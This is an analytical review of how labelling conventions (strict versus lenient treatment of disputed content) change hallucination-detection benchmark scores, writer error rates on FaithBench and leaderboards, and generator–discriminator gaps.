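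The procedure for rechecking labels can determine which kind of mistake a team finds. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) prompted an LLM to suggest as many errors as possible in the DeFacto summaries, then had people accept or reject the suggestions. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent. Under the old labels, a perfect detector would have scored only 74% on these summaries, because its 128 correct detections would have counted as false alarms. But a search for missed errors cannot show how many of the errors in the original labels were not really errors.

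### Building items that people can agree on

Another approach is to build a benchmark with few disputed items from the start. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, did this after examining 101 summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark of news summaries. AggreFact labelled all 101 consistent, but GPT-4 judged them inconsistent. In 80 cases, GPT-4's explanation correctly identified at least one error.

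They decided against repairing the benchmark. Checking disagreements with GPT-4 would correct only the labels that GPT-4 happened to dispute, and relabelling everything would be expensive, with no guarantee that the new labels would be better. They built a new benchmark, SummEdits, in three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a short summary of it, and rejects the summary if it contains any error or is badly written.
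2. An LLM makes many small changes to each accepted summary, some of which alter its meaning.
3. The same annotator labels each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers discard the borderline ones.

For example, one summary describes a method that helps "when training data is limited". Replacing "novel" with "new" elsewhere in the sentence leaves it consistent, but changing "limited" to "abundant" makes it wrong. The annotator already knows the document and has approved the rest of the summary, so they only need to check the edit. An ordinary annotator has to search the whole document for anything that might contradict any part of the summary, then decide whether each small departure matters.

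The team encouraged annotators to choose "borderline" whenever they were unsure, including when an edit required subjective interpretation. About 6% of the edited summaries received that label. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 after the team removed every item that any annotator had called borderline. Part of this increase is automatic, because removing an item that one annotator called borderline and another called consistent removes a disagreement. Even the 0.82 is well above most of the figures for ordinary summaries.

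The final benchmark has 6,348 summaries from ten kinds of text, including news, US legislation and Shakespeare's plays. GPT-4, the strongest detector in the test, had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. It reached 88.9% when it also received the original summary, so most of its difficulty was in finding the relevant part of the document, a skill a benchmark should test. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current detectors perform.

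Among the inconsistent summaries in SummEdits, 78% had a changed name or phrase and 48% had a word replaced by its opposite, with some containing both. Real summarisers also draw doubtful inferences and shift the emphasis, but SummEdits was designed to exclude cases that depend on interpretation. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't directly measure how often summarisers make errors, because its errors are artificial. It is a good test of whether a detector notices a clear change of fact, but not of how the detector treats disputed content.

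### Matching the treatment to the question

Removing disputed items can make detectors with opposite conventions look equally good. In the newsroom with 800 clearly faithful summaries, 120 clearly unfaithful ones and 80 disputed ones, two detectors each pass 95% of the clearly faithful summaries and flag 90% of the clearly unfaithful ones. The lenient detector flags 8 of the disputed summaries, while the strict one flags 72.

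| How the 80 disputed summaries count | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| As unfaithful | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| As faithful | 92.3% | 88.6% |

The top row gives each detector's balanced accuracy on cases with a clear answer. Koupaee and colleagues measured this after removing ambiguous sentences, and it suits a researcher who wants to know whether a detector interprets text accurately. The newsroom needs the row for its own convention. Researchers who publish only the top row should at least report how many items they removed and how they chose them.

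*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* also removes true additions and ambiguous sentences from its main scores, but adds a measure that keeps them. This measure checks whether a detector rates supported sentences above disputed ones and disputed ones above fabrications. It avoids forcing a yes-or-no label on disputed sentences, but assumes that everyone would rank the classes in the same order.

Keeping the original labels is appropriate for measuring how closely a detector matches a particular group of annotators, or for comparing it with detectors in older papers. But scores on those labels don't show which detector is more accurate if one has learned the annotators' mistakes, as DeBERTa-v3 had.

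Correcting labels can show how well a detector applies a rule, if the reviewers have a written rule to follow. They should judge each item before seeing the old label or a model's explanation. They should also check a random sample of the undisputed items. If they find no errors in 50 of them, the error rate among the rest is probably below about 6%. Errors at nearly that rate could still change the scores meaningfully, so a larger sample is better.

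When readers reasonably differ about the standard, the most informative choice is to publish scores under both a strict and a lenient convention. The closest 2026 result for leading models comes from Valjakka and colleagues, who tested answers to questions instead of summaries. Their counts give these balanced accuracies against human labels for factual correctness:

| Detector | Faithfulness-style instruction | Factual-correctness instruction |
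|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 87% |

Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be a far better detector than GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness-style instruction, but the two score almost the same when the instruction matches the labels. GPT-5.4 missed only 4 of the 401 answers the annotator judged incorrect, so its lower score is mostly due to applying the instruction strictly.

The experiment changed the instruction but kept one set of human labels, so GPT-5.4's 61% does not show how accurately it judges faithfulness.

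## How the convention changes the measured rate of unfaithful summaries

A writer's error rate can change with the convention even if its summaries stay the same. FaithBench is the best dataset for showing this because its annotators labelled clear errors and disputed content separately, so researchers can calculate the error rate for the same summaries under several conventions.

### FaithBench under three conventions

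FaithBench contains summaries of each passage by ten LLMs from 2024 or earlier, many of them small or inexpensive. The version that Bao and colleagues published in 2025 covers 75 passages, up from 66 in their 2024 preprint. Annotators marked each doubtful span of words and gave it one of three labels. The guidelines included these examples:

| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
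| Benign | 23% of a university's students are minorities, and its international students come from 90 nations | The university has a diverse student body |
| Questionable | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Unwanted | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |

The labels are hard to apply consistently. One passage names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the annotators labelled "film" in the summary benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020. The annotators labelled "the disease" in its summary unwanted because the passage doesn't mention a disease. Most readers could work out both details, so even a count limited to unwanted content includes some disputed items.

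Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, 0.68 when benign summaries were included, and 0.58 when labels were grouped as acceptable (consistent or benign), questionable and unwanted. As with SummEdits, part of the difference is automatic. Bao and colleagues reported almost the same figures in the preprint. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, so a new group that did not discuss its verdicts would probably agree less.

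Each summary received the most severe label that any annotator gave any part of it. The table shows the percentage of each writer's summaries that count as unfaithful under three conventions, with the writer's rank in brackets.

| Writer | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1=) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1=) | 61% (1) |
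| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3=) | 55% (3) | 68% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3=) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% (5) | 67% (6) | 77% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6) | 64% (5) | 69% (4) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65% (7) | 75% (7) | 80% (6) |
| Command R | 68% (8) | 84% (10) | 92% (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 69% (9) | 77% (8) | 84% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (10) | 79% (9) | 85% (9) |

Across all ten writers, the rate of unfaithful summaries rises from 57% under the most lenient convention to 77% under the strictest. The rule for combining annotators' labels matters less here. Tamber and colleagues used the same annotations but gave each summary the most severe label that a majority supported, which lowers the two rates to 53% and 73%.

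With only 75 summaries per writer, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so small differences in rank mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from joint third to seventh is harder to attribute to chance. It has 3 more unfaithful summaries than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the lenient convention and 16 more under the strict one. The preprint shows the same pattern. Claude's rate rises from 49% to 62% and then 84%, and its rank falls from fourth to joint seventh, while GPT-4o's rate rises from 39% to 52% and then 66%.

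### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in the ranking

Sixteen of Claude's 75 summaries (21%) contained benign content, meaning true details or reasonable inferences that the passage doesn't state, and nothing worse. The other nine writers averaged about six such summaries each. Claude made fewer clear errors than most of the writers but added benign content more often. A reader who welcomes these additions would rank Claude near the top, while one who wants only what the passage says would prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model.

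Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks better in VeriGray, which relabelled some of FaithBench's summaries and put true additions in a separate class. In the first version of *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, it had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences of any writer, at 3%.

The separate class does not explain the whole contrast, because 48% of Claude's FaithBench summaries contained something unwanted even when benign content is excluded. Some of the difference arises because FaithBench's figure is a share of summaries, while VeriGray's is a share of sentences. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If 3% of sentences were unfaithful, independently of one another, about 14% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one, which is still far below 48%.

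The selection of passages probably contributed too. VeriGray excluded passages less than twice as long as their summaries, and Bao and colleagues had found that models often add unsupported details when a passage is short.

The two teams also labelled some sentences differently. In one passage, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to "Syrian airspace". FaithBench's annotators all labelled the sentence unwanted, but VeriGray's called it ambiguous because "its" could mean more than one thing. FaithBench's label seems better here, since Turkey had little reason to order a jet out of another country's airspace.

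### The effect of choosing difficult passages

The rates in the FaithBench table don't show how often models make errors in everyday use, because the passages came from Vectara's leaderboard, which included some specifically to trick models. One of these mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure, then an album of the same name by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly said the song was on Taylor's album.

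Bao and colleagues then ran five detectors on the leaderboard's summaries and shortlisted 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They later removed passages that were garbled or required specialist knowledge of sport. Shortlisting by disagreement saved the annotators time on obvious cases, but it also excluded most of the passages that writers summarise well.

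The selection affected the detectors even more directly. If two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faithful, exactly one of them is right, so on a set made up only of such disagreements their accuracies must average 50%, however good they are elsewhere. When five detectors disagree, anywhere from one to four of them can be right, and FaithBench also includes some summaries on which all five agreed. Its selection therefore does not force an exact average, but it does pull the five detectors' scores towards chance. In the published results, four of them had balanced accuracies between 51% and 56%.

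Detectors that played no part in the selection also did poorly. The best of them, RAGAS, which used GPT-4o to check claims separately, reached 62%. So the passages really are difficult, the labels are debatable, or both. Such scores are a poor measure of detection in general. Tamber and colleagues found that, with one prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 62.5% on FaithBench's consistent and unwanted summaries, but between 80% and 85% on three other datasets.

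Selecting difficult summaries for a benchmark can raise the measured rate of unfaithful summaries and lower the measured accuracy of detectors. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 summaries are easy and 100 are difficult. Of the easy summaries, 2% are unfaithful, and a detector judges 98% correctly. Half of the difficult ones are unfaithful, and the detector judges only 55 correctly. Overall, 6.8% of the summaries are unfaithful and the detector is right 93.7% of the time. A benchmark containing only the difficult summaries would report that 50% are unfaithful and that the detector is right 55% of the time.

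Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used the full set of passages, and in August 2025 the best models' hallucination rates on it were between 0.6% and 1.3%. Selection probably explains much of the gap between these rates and FaithBench's, but the leaderboard also covered newer models and used an automatic judge, which may have missed errors that people would have caught.

### Automatic judges as conventions

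When an automatic judge replaces annotators, its tendencies become part of the convention, even if they are undocumented. Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge had to give yes-or-no verdicts even on FaithBench's disputed summaries, those labeled questionable or benign. It flagged 81% of the unwanted summaries, 57% of the questionable, 40% of the benign and 13% of the consistent, so its standard lies between the strict and lenient conventions.

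A judge like this penalises writers that add true details, but not as much as a strict annotator would. Suppose two writers each produce 1,000 summaries, 50 of them with unwanted content. Another 50 of the first writer's summaries and 200 of the second's have only benign content. A lenient annotator would give both writers a rate of 5%, and a strict one would give them 10% and 25%. At FaithJudge's rates, the judge would give them about 18.1% and 22.1%. Both of the judge's figures include many false alarms on consistent summaries, which should be rarer on ordinary passages than on FaithBench's.

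On Vectara's old leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth among FaithBench's ten writers, closer to its place under the strict convention than under the lenient one. Vectara's detector may therefore have been flagging benign additions. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one model and the leaderboard used many more passages than FaithBench.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* compares two judges on the same texts. Nine open-weight models turned structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. Each set of facts had a true version, a counterfactual version with real names or dates swapped in, and a fictional version. One counterfactual set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical year, 1620.

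The judges rated faithfulness to the supplied facts from 1 to 5. Compared with true input, counterfactual input lowered the average score from Kimi K3 by 0.049 points and the average from DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview by 0.177, more than three times as much. Researchers who used only DeepSeek could have concluded that models often let their own knowledge override the input, but with only Kimi they would have found almost no effect.

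The two judges had the same instructions, so the written rule did not cause the difference between them, but Kimi applied it better. On 108 texts not used to tune the prompt, Kimi's weighted kappa with human ratings, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.71, and DeepSeek's was 0.35. Some of the difference between the judges is therefore probably error by DeepSeek rather than a defensible alternative standard. Readers who see only one published figure can't tell error from a different standard, because both change the writers' scores in the same way.

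Kimi, the better judge, was still biased. In a sample of 648 texts, it scored texts based on true input 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts based on counterfactual input only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi's scores, so the penalty could easily come from the judge rather than the writers. Subtracting the bias from the overall result would be wrong, however, because the sample was balanced to cover a range of scores.

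### Current leaderboards and their rules

Vectara replaced its test set in late 2025 and now asks each model on its leaderboard to summarise more than 7,700 unpublished articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. FACTS Grounding, a Google leaderboard, tests long answers based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of FACTS Grounding, which uses new judges. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and holds the private questions (Google DeepMind, 2025).

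| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's task | A summary of at most 20% of the article's length | A long response based on a document |
| What counts as an error | A score below 0.5 on Vectara's detector | A response not fully grounded in the document |
| Judge | One specialised detector, HHEM | Automated judge models |
| Published score | Share of summaries with an error | Share of responses that pass |

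Vectara instructs writers to keep the article's tone and not to use inference or outside knowledge, so even a true addition breaks the rules. But the published error rate depends on what HHEM flags, and Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, describe most details of its training as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the rules how consistently HHEM penalises true additions, or whether it flags changes of tone.

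The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 64% to 77% on whole summaries from the three datasets other than FaithBench. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better. Even so, when a model's measured rate is a few per cent, false alarms could make up much of it.

Vectara also leaves refusals out of the error rate. If a model would write 80 unfaithful summaries of 1,000 articles, but refuses the 50 hardest articles and so avoids 30 of those errors, its measured rate falls from 8% to 5.3%. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate so that readers can spot this. Its list of the 25 best models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time, a threshold the model in this example would just meet.

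At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. The lowest rate was several times higher than on the old leaderboard. Vectara had changed the articles and the instructions, and expected the longer, harder texts to produce more errors, so the increase does not mean that models had become less faithful.

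Failure rates on FACTS Grounding are higher still. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

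Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard. The two benchmarks use different tasks, documents and judges, so neither figure is the model's general rate of unfaithful writing. The published scores don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

On both leaderboards, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an older Gemini model. It may have made more real errors, or it may have added more true background, as GPT-5 seems to have done in VeriGray. The difference matters to users, but both leaderboards combine all failures into one score. Vectara could investigate by having people check 200 flagged summaries from each model and reporting how many contained only true additions or reasonable inferences. It would also need to check some summaries that HHEM had passed, because a model whose additions HHEM failed to flag would otherwise look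 more faithful than it is.

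## How the convention changes the gap between writing and judging

Relabelling disputed summaries changes a model's score as a writer and, if the model also serves as a detector, its score as a judge. How much the gap between the two scores changes depends on how researchers measure it.

### Two measures of the gap

The first measure is a model's balanced accuracy as a detector minus the share of its own summaries that are faithful. If its balanced accuracy is 85% and 80% of its summaries are faithful, the gap is +5 points.

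The gap is a model's balanced accuracy as a judge minus its share of faithful summaries as a writer, but these two scores are on different scales. A detector that flips a coin has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whereas the share of faithful summaries has no such baseline. A model that wrote only 40% faithful summaries and judged by coin flip would therefore have a gap of +10 points. Balanced accuracy also ignores how common unfaithful summaries are, which is what the writing score measures.

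The second measure is how much the share of faithful summaries rises when only those the detector passes are kept. Suppose 95% of a model's summaries are faithful and, when used as a detector, the model catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and passes 90% of faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, so the first measure is −10 points. But filtering raises the share of faithful summaries from 95% to 98.8%, so the second measure is +3.8 points.

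The first measure is positive only if balanced accuracy exceeds the writing score. The second is positive whenever balanced accuracy is above 50%, because the detector then removes a larger share of unfaithful summaries than of faithful ones. A good writer can therefore easily have a negative gap on the first measure and a positive gap on the second.

The gain can also be written as

gain = u × (1 − m / k)

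where u is the share of summaries that are unfaithful, m is the share of those that the detector passes, and k is the share of all summaries that it passes. A stricter convention raises u, so it raises the gain unless the detector also misses a larger share of the unfaithful summaries.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as a gain of this kind. They point out that a model already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so they also divide the gain by the room left for improvement. For a single pool of summaries, this relative gain is 1 − m/k, which does not depend on u. Their main experiments used mathematics problems, where the correct answer isn't in dispute.

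The second measure also has a weakness, because it ignores how many summaries the detector rejects. A detector that passes only one summary in a hundred gets the largest possible gain if that summary is faithful. Researchers can avoid this by having the detector choose the best of several drafts for each article, so that every article still gets a summary.

### The origin of generator–discriminator gaps

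Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) introduced this way of comparing writing and judging in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe the flaws. To measure the gap, they had a model write two summaries and pick one, then compared the chosen summaries with the model's ordinary output.

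The researchers preferred this measure to accuracy for two reasons. Better writers produce fewer flawed summaries, so they would have had to adjust accuracy scores for each model's mix of good and flawed summaries. Accuracy also rewards a detector for recognising difficult questions, but they wanted to test whether it could tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The gap was consistently positive except where models could not do the task at all.

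However, their labels counted a summary as flawed if a labeller wrote any criticism of it, whether about missing information, accuracy, poor writing or anything else, so they did not measure faithfulness. In one example, the criticism is that a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game.

The labels also depended on whether people had help finding flaws. Working alone, labellers criticised 54% of the best model's summaries. When they also saw criticisms written by the model, they criticised 78%. The share of summaries counted as flawless therefore fell from 46% to 22%, although the same model wrote them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra criticisms were nitpicking and that they had no objective way to tell which summaries were good.

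### One hundred summaries

An invented example shows how much the convention can matter. A model writes 100 summaries, of which 70 are clearly faithful, 10 are clearly unfaithful and 20 are disputed. The model then judges the same summaries and flags some as unfaithful: 1 of the clearly faithful ones, 9 of the clearly unfaithful ones and 18 of the disputed ones.

Under the lenient convention, 90 summaries are faithful. The detector passes 71 of them (78.9%) and catches 9 of the 10 unfaithful ones (90%), so its balanced accuracy is 84.4%. Of the 72 summaries it passes, 71 (98.6%) are faithful. Under the strict convention, 70 summaries are faithful. The detector passes 69 of them and catches 27 of the 30 unfaithful ones.

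The table compares this strict detector with a lenient one that gives the same verdicts on the clear cases but flags only 6 of the 20 disputed summaries.

| Detector | Disputed summaries count as | Writing | Judging | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 18) | Faithful | 90% | 84.4% | −5.6 | +8.6 |
| Strict | Unfaithful | 70% | 94.3% | +24.3 | +25.8 |
| Strict | Removed | 87.5% | 94.3% | +6.8 | +11.1 |
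| Lenient (flags 6) | Faithful | 90% | 91.1% | +1.1 | +8.8 |
| Lenient | Unfaithful | 70% | 74.3% | +4.3 | +12.1 |
| Lenient | Removed | 87.5% | 94.3% | +6.8 | +11.1 |

The choice of convention changes the first measure by 30 points and reverses its sign with the strict detector, but changes it by only 3 points with the lenient one. The change is small with the lenient detector because the strict convention lowers the writing and judging scores by similar amounts.

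Song and colleagues' relative gain stays at 86% under both conventions for the strict detector, because that detector misses a tenth of the unfaithful summaries either way. For the lenient detector, the gain falls from 88% to 40% when the labels become strict. Dividing by the room for improvement therefore corrects for the number of unfaithful summaries, but not for a detector that applies a different standard from the labels.

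Annotators might also judge the disputed summaries case by case, as most real annotators do. Depending on which of the 20 they marked unfaithful, the first measure for the strict detector could be from −11.3 to +25.5 points, so it can fall outside the range between the strict and lenient results.

### When a small gap comes from the labels

If researchers find that a model judges no better than it writes, someone could argue that the labels are to blame. The model and the annotators might disagree mainly about disputed summaries, and the researchers would then be counting judgments as errors that another reasonable convention would count as correct.

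The strict detector's results fit this argument well. Under the lenient convention, its output differs from 20 labels, 18 of them on disputed summaries. If the annotators adopt the strict convention, the gap goes from slightly negative to large.

But this argument is incomplete, because relabelling also changes the writing score. If annotators move all 20 disputed summaries from unfaithful to faithful, the writing score rises by 20 points whatever the detector does. The first measure then increases only if balanced accuracy rises by more than 20 points, which in this example requires the detector to flag 4 or fewer of the 20. The lenient detector flags 6, so its gap narrows from +4.3 to +1.1 points, even though lenient labels match its verdicts better. Showing that the labels were too strict therefore doesn't by itself explain a small gap.

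A negative gap can also be real, because a writer can choose what to say. A model that can't judge faithfulness can still write faithfully by copying the source's sentences, as one system in Rashkin and colleagues' study did. A detector has to check whatever another writer wrote, including loose paraphrases and inferences that a cautious writer would avoid.

### When a large gap comes from the instructions

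A large positive gap may only mean that the model received different instructions for writing and judging, even though it seems to show that the model makes errors it can recognize. For example, a model asked for a helpful summary may appropriately explain a technical term. If a researcher then asks the same model to flag everything the source does not support, it will flag its own explanation.

Detector prompts can be very strict. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to accept only what the document directly supports or "trivially" entails, and to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. These instructions suit a study of the strict rule, but few people asking for a summary would give them to the writer.

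The remedy is to give the writer the rule too. Suppose that in the invented example this halves the disputed summaries by making 10 of them clearly faithful. If the detector still flags 1 clearly faithful summary and nine-tenths of the rest, the writing score under the strict convention rises from 70% to 80%, and the first measure falls from +24.3 to +14.4 points. About 10 points of the original gap would then have come from not telling the writer the rule, and the remaining 14.4 points could reflect a real difference in ability.

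A mismatch matters only if the writer uses the freedom it has. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested summaries by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For one dataset, SciNews, the prompt invited the models to explain specialist terms in research papers to general readers. GPT-5.4 then checked every summary claim by claim, once against the source paper and the web, and once against the source paper alone.

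With only the paper as evidence, 68.9% of the claims in the human-written SciNews summaries had support, compared with an average of 74.1% for the models. When web evidence was also allowed, the human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries. The stricter check lowered the models' scores only slightly. GPT-5.4 scored 75.2% on SciNews and between 74.8% and 78.9% on the other four datasets, where the prompts had forbidden outside information. The human writers had added far more background than the models, so checking against the paper alone mostly penalised them.

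Researchers can also create a mismatch by teaching the annotators' standard only to the detector. Giving GPT-4o the annotated examples that Tamber and colleagues use in FaithJudge raised its balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 62.5% to 79.5%. That would add 17 points to the first measure for any writer. Part of the improvement probably came from learning the annotators' standard, and part from seeing errors marked in similar summaries.

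Some large gaps may be real. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that judging needs much less capacity than writing, because a writer has to plan a whole text while a judge only has to notice inconsistencies, which a model's internal states may already reveal. If so, a gap should remain even when the writer and the judge are given the same rule.

### One unstated convention in both roles

If nobody states a rule, a model may apply its own to both writing and judging. A model that considers reasonable inferences acceptable will write them and also accept them when judging. Suppose the detector in the invented example flags none of the 20 disputed summaries but judges the clear cases as before. The first measure is then +4.4 points under the lenient convention, which matches the model's own, and −5.7 points under the strict one. The strict result makes the model look worse at judging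 than at writing, although it applied the same standard to both.

This is the best argument that a small gap is due to the labels. It also suggests a limit on self-checking, since filtering will not remove unfaithful content that the model classifies as faithful. Under the strict convention, this detector raises the share of faithful summaries by only 6.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the strict detector.

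Models seem to have their own standards. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same prompt but disagreed with each other on 37 of the 100 contested SummEval summaries that people reviewed. In 33 of those cases, only Gemini flagged the summary. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, likewise found that some LLM judges consistently marked too many errors and others too few.

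Models' ratings of their own summaries also provide indirect evidence. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, all five models rated the faithfulness of every summary from 1 to 5. The paper gives the difference in ratings between human and model summaries with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries, which is enough to estimate how each model rated itself.

| Model | Human lead, four other judges | Human lead, all five judges | Implied lead in the model's own rating |
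|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | +0.08 |

Four of the five models apparently rated their own summaries as more faithful than the human ones, while the other judges rated the human ones as more faithful. Rounding could change the last column by about 0.05, which doesn't affect the pattern.

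A shared convention would explain this, but so would a preference for familiar wording or a failure to detect one's own mistakes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sorting the passages on which a model and the other judges disagree. If most are true additions and inferences, the model is probably applying its own convention. If many are wrong names and dates, it is missing errors.

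Some researchers compare rankings instead of subtracting one score from another. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) tests whether the models that judge best also write best, using one set of preferences as the standard for both. Comparing rankings avoids the problem of unlike scales, but the shared standard could create some of the agreement between them. If the standard is strict, a model that tends to be strict will do well in both roles, even if it reads no more accurately than a lenient one.

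The gain from filtering is also misleading if the same detector selects the summaries and supplies the final labels, because every summary it keeps then counts as faithful. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define the gap relative to a stated measure of quality. In their work on creative writing, that measure was a score from a separate model, GPT-5.2. The separation matters because when they trained a model on a judge's scores under a fixed set of criteria, the scores rose almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate in a separate evaluation did not consistently improve.

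### Errors under every convention

A researcher who finds a small or negative gap can object that many of the errors a detector misses don't depend on the convention. For example, a wrong date is an error whether or not the annotator accepts inferences.

This objection holds for some detectors. Suppose a detector passes all 20 disputed summaries, flags 1 of the clearly faithful ones and catches 5 of the 10 clear errors. The first measure is then negative however the annotators sort the 20 disputed summaries. It is −15.6 points under the lenient convention, −12.4 under the strict one and −13.2 with the disputed summaries removed.

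Current models do make such errors when they write summaries. In a case study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had its five models write an abstract of the paper itself and told them not to go beyond what it states. All five made at least one mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reported eight linguistic metrics instead of seven and named the wrong agreement coefficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro called one of the tools "FactCheck" when its name is FaStFact. These are errors under every convention discussed above, though summaries of a single paper can't show how common they are.

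Detectors still miss errors when researchers exclude the disputed cases. In the first version of *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, GPT-5 caught 67.9% of the unfaithful sentences with true additions and ambiguous sentences excluded. Some of the labels may have been wrong, despite the annotators' rechecking.

People also miss clear errors, so some errors go unlabelled. Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help from a model. If a detector catches errors that annotators missed, the measured gap is too small under every convention, and rewriting the guidelines would not fix it.

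The objection and the argument about labels can both be true of the same detector. Researchers can test whether the labels explain the gap by calculating it under both conventions and again without the disputed summaries. If the gap is negative in all three cases, the choice between strict and lenient labels probably isn't the cause. If its sign changes, the gap mostly reflects how the detector treats disputed content.

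### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the gap between writing and judging summaries while changing the convention for both. Several studies measured parts of the gap under a single convention.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* comes close to measuring the gap, because GPT-5 was both a writer and a detector. In the first version of the data, 15% of the sentences GPT-5 wrote were true additions or ambiguous, and about 93% of the rest were faithful. Its balanced accuracy as a detector was 80.0%, so the first measure, accuracy minus the share of faithful sentences, is −13 points. If GPT-5 detected its own errors as well as other writers' errors, filtering out the sentences it flagged would raise the share of faithful sentences by about 4.5 points.

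That condition may not hold, because Song and colleagues found that filtering helps less as the writer gets stronger, and GPT-5 was one of the stronger writers in the dataset.

The published figures don't include GPT-5's exact verdicts on the disputed sentences, but detectors in this study mostly passed them. If GPT-5 passed 80% of them, the first measure would be about −15 points under the lenient convention and −16 under the strict one. The gap would then barely change, as with the lenient detector in the invented example, even though the writing score would drop from 94% to 79%.

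The unit of judgement would affect the gap much more. If 93% of sentences are faithful and errors are independent, only about 69% of five-sentence summaries are free of errors. A researcher who compared that figure with the sentence-level balanced accuracy of 80% would report a gap of +11 points instead of −13.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-Refine*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on summaries that Tang and colleagues had labelled. The two models' balanced accuracies at detecting unfaithful sentences were between 72% and 78%. In another test, the models had to find the one faithful summary in a set. When the set also contained two unfaithful summaries, Claude succeeded 84.6% of the time for interviews and 78.1% for council meetings, while GPT-4o succeeded 73.1% of the time for interviews and 62.5% for council meetings. A random choice would succeed a third of the time.

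The gains from selection are large, but each percentage is based on only about 30 sets. Wan and colleagues used only articles for which exactly one of five summaries was faithful, and other models had written the summaries. The results show that the two models could pick out better summaries under Tang and colleagues' rules, but they don't show that either model judged better than it wrote.

Other studies measured the benefit of selecting or revising summaries. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that combining preference training with reranking candidate summaries raised an automatic faithfulness score by about 8%. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), models evaluated and then revised summaries, which improved accuracy by up to 33% for poor summaries and hardly at all for good ones. A strict convention would class more summaries as poor, so the same procedure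 could look more useful, provided the model recognises and removes the disputed content.

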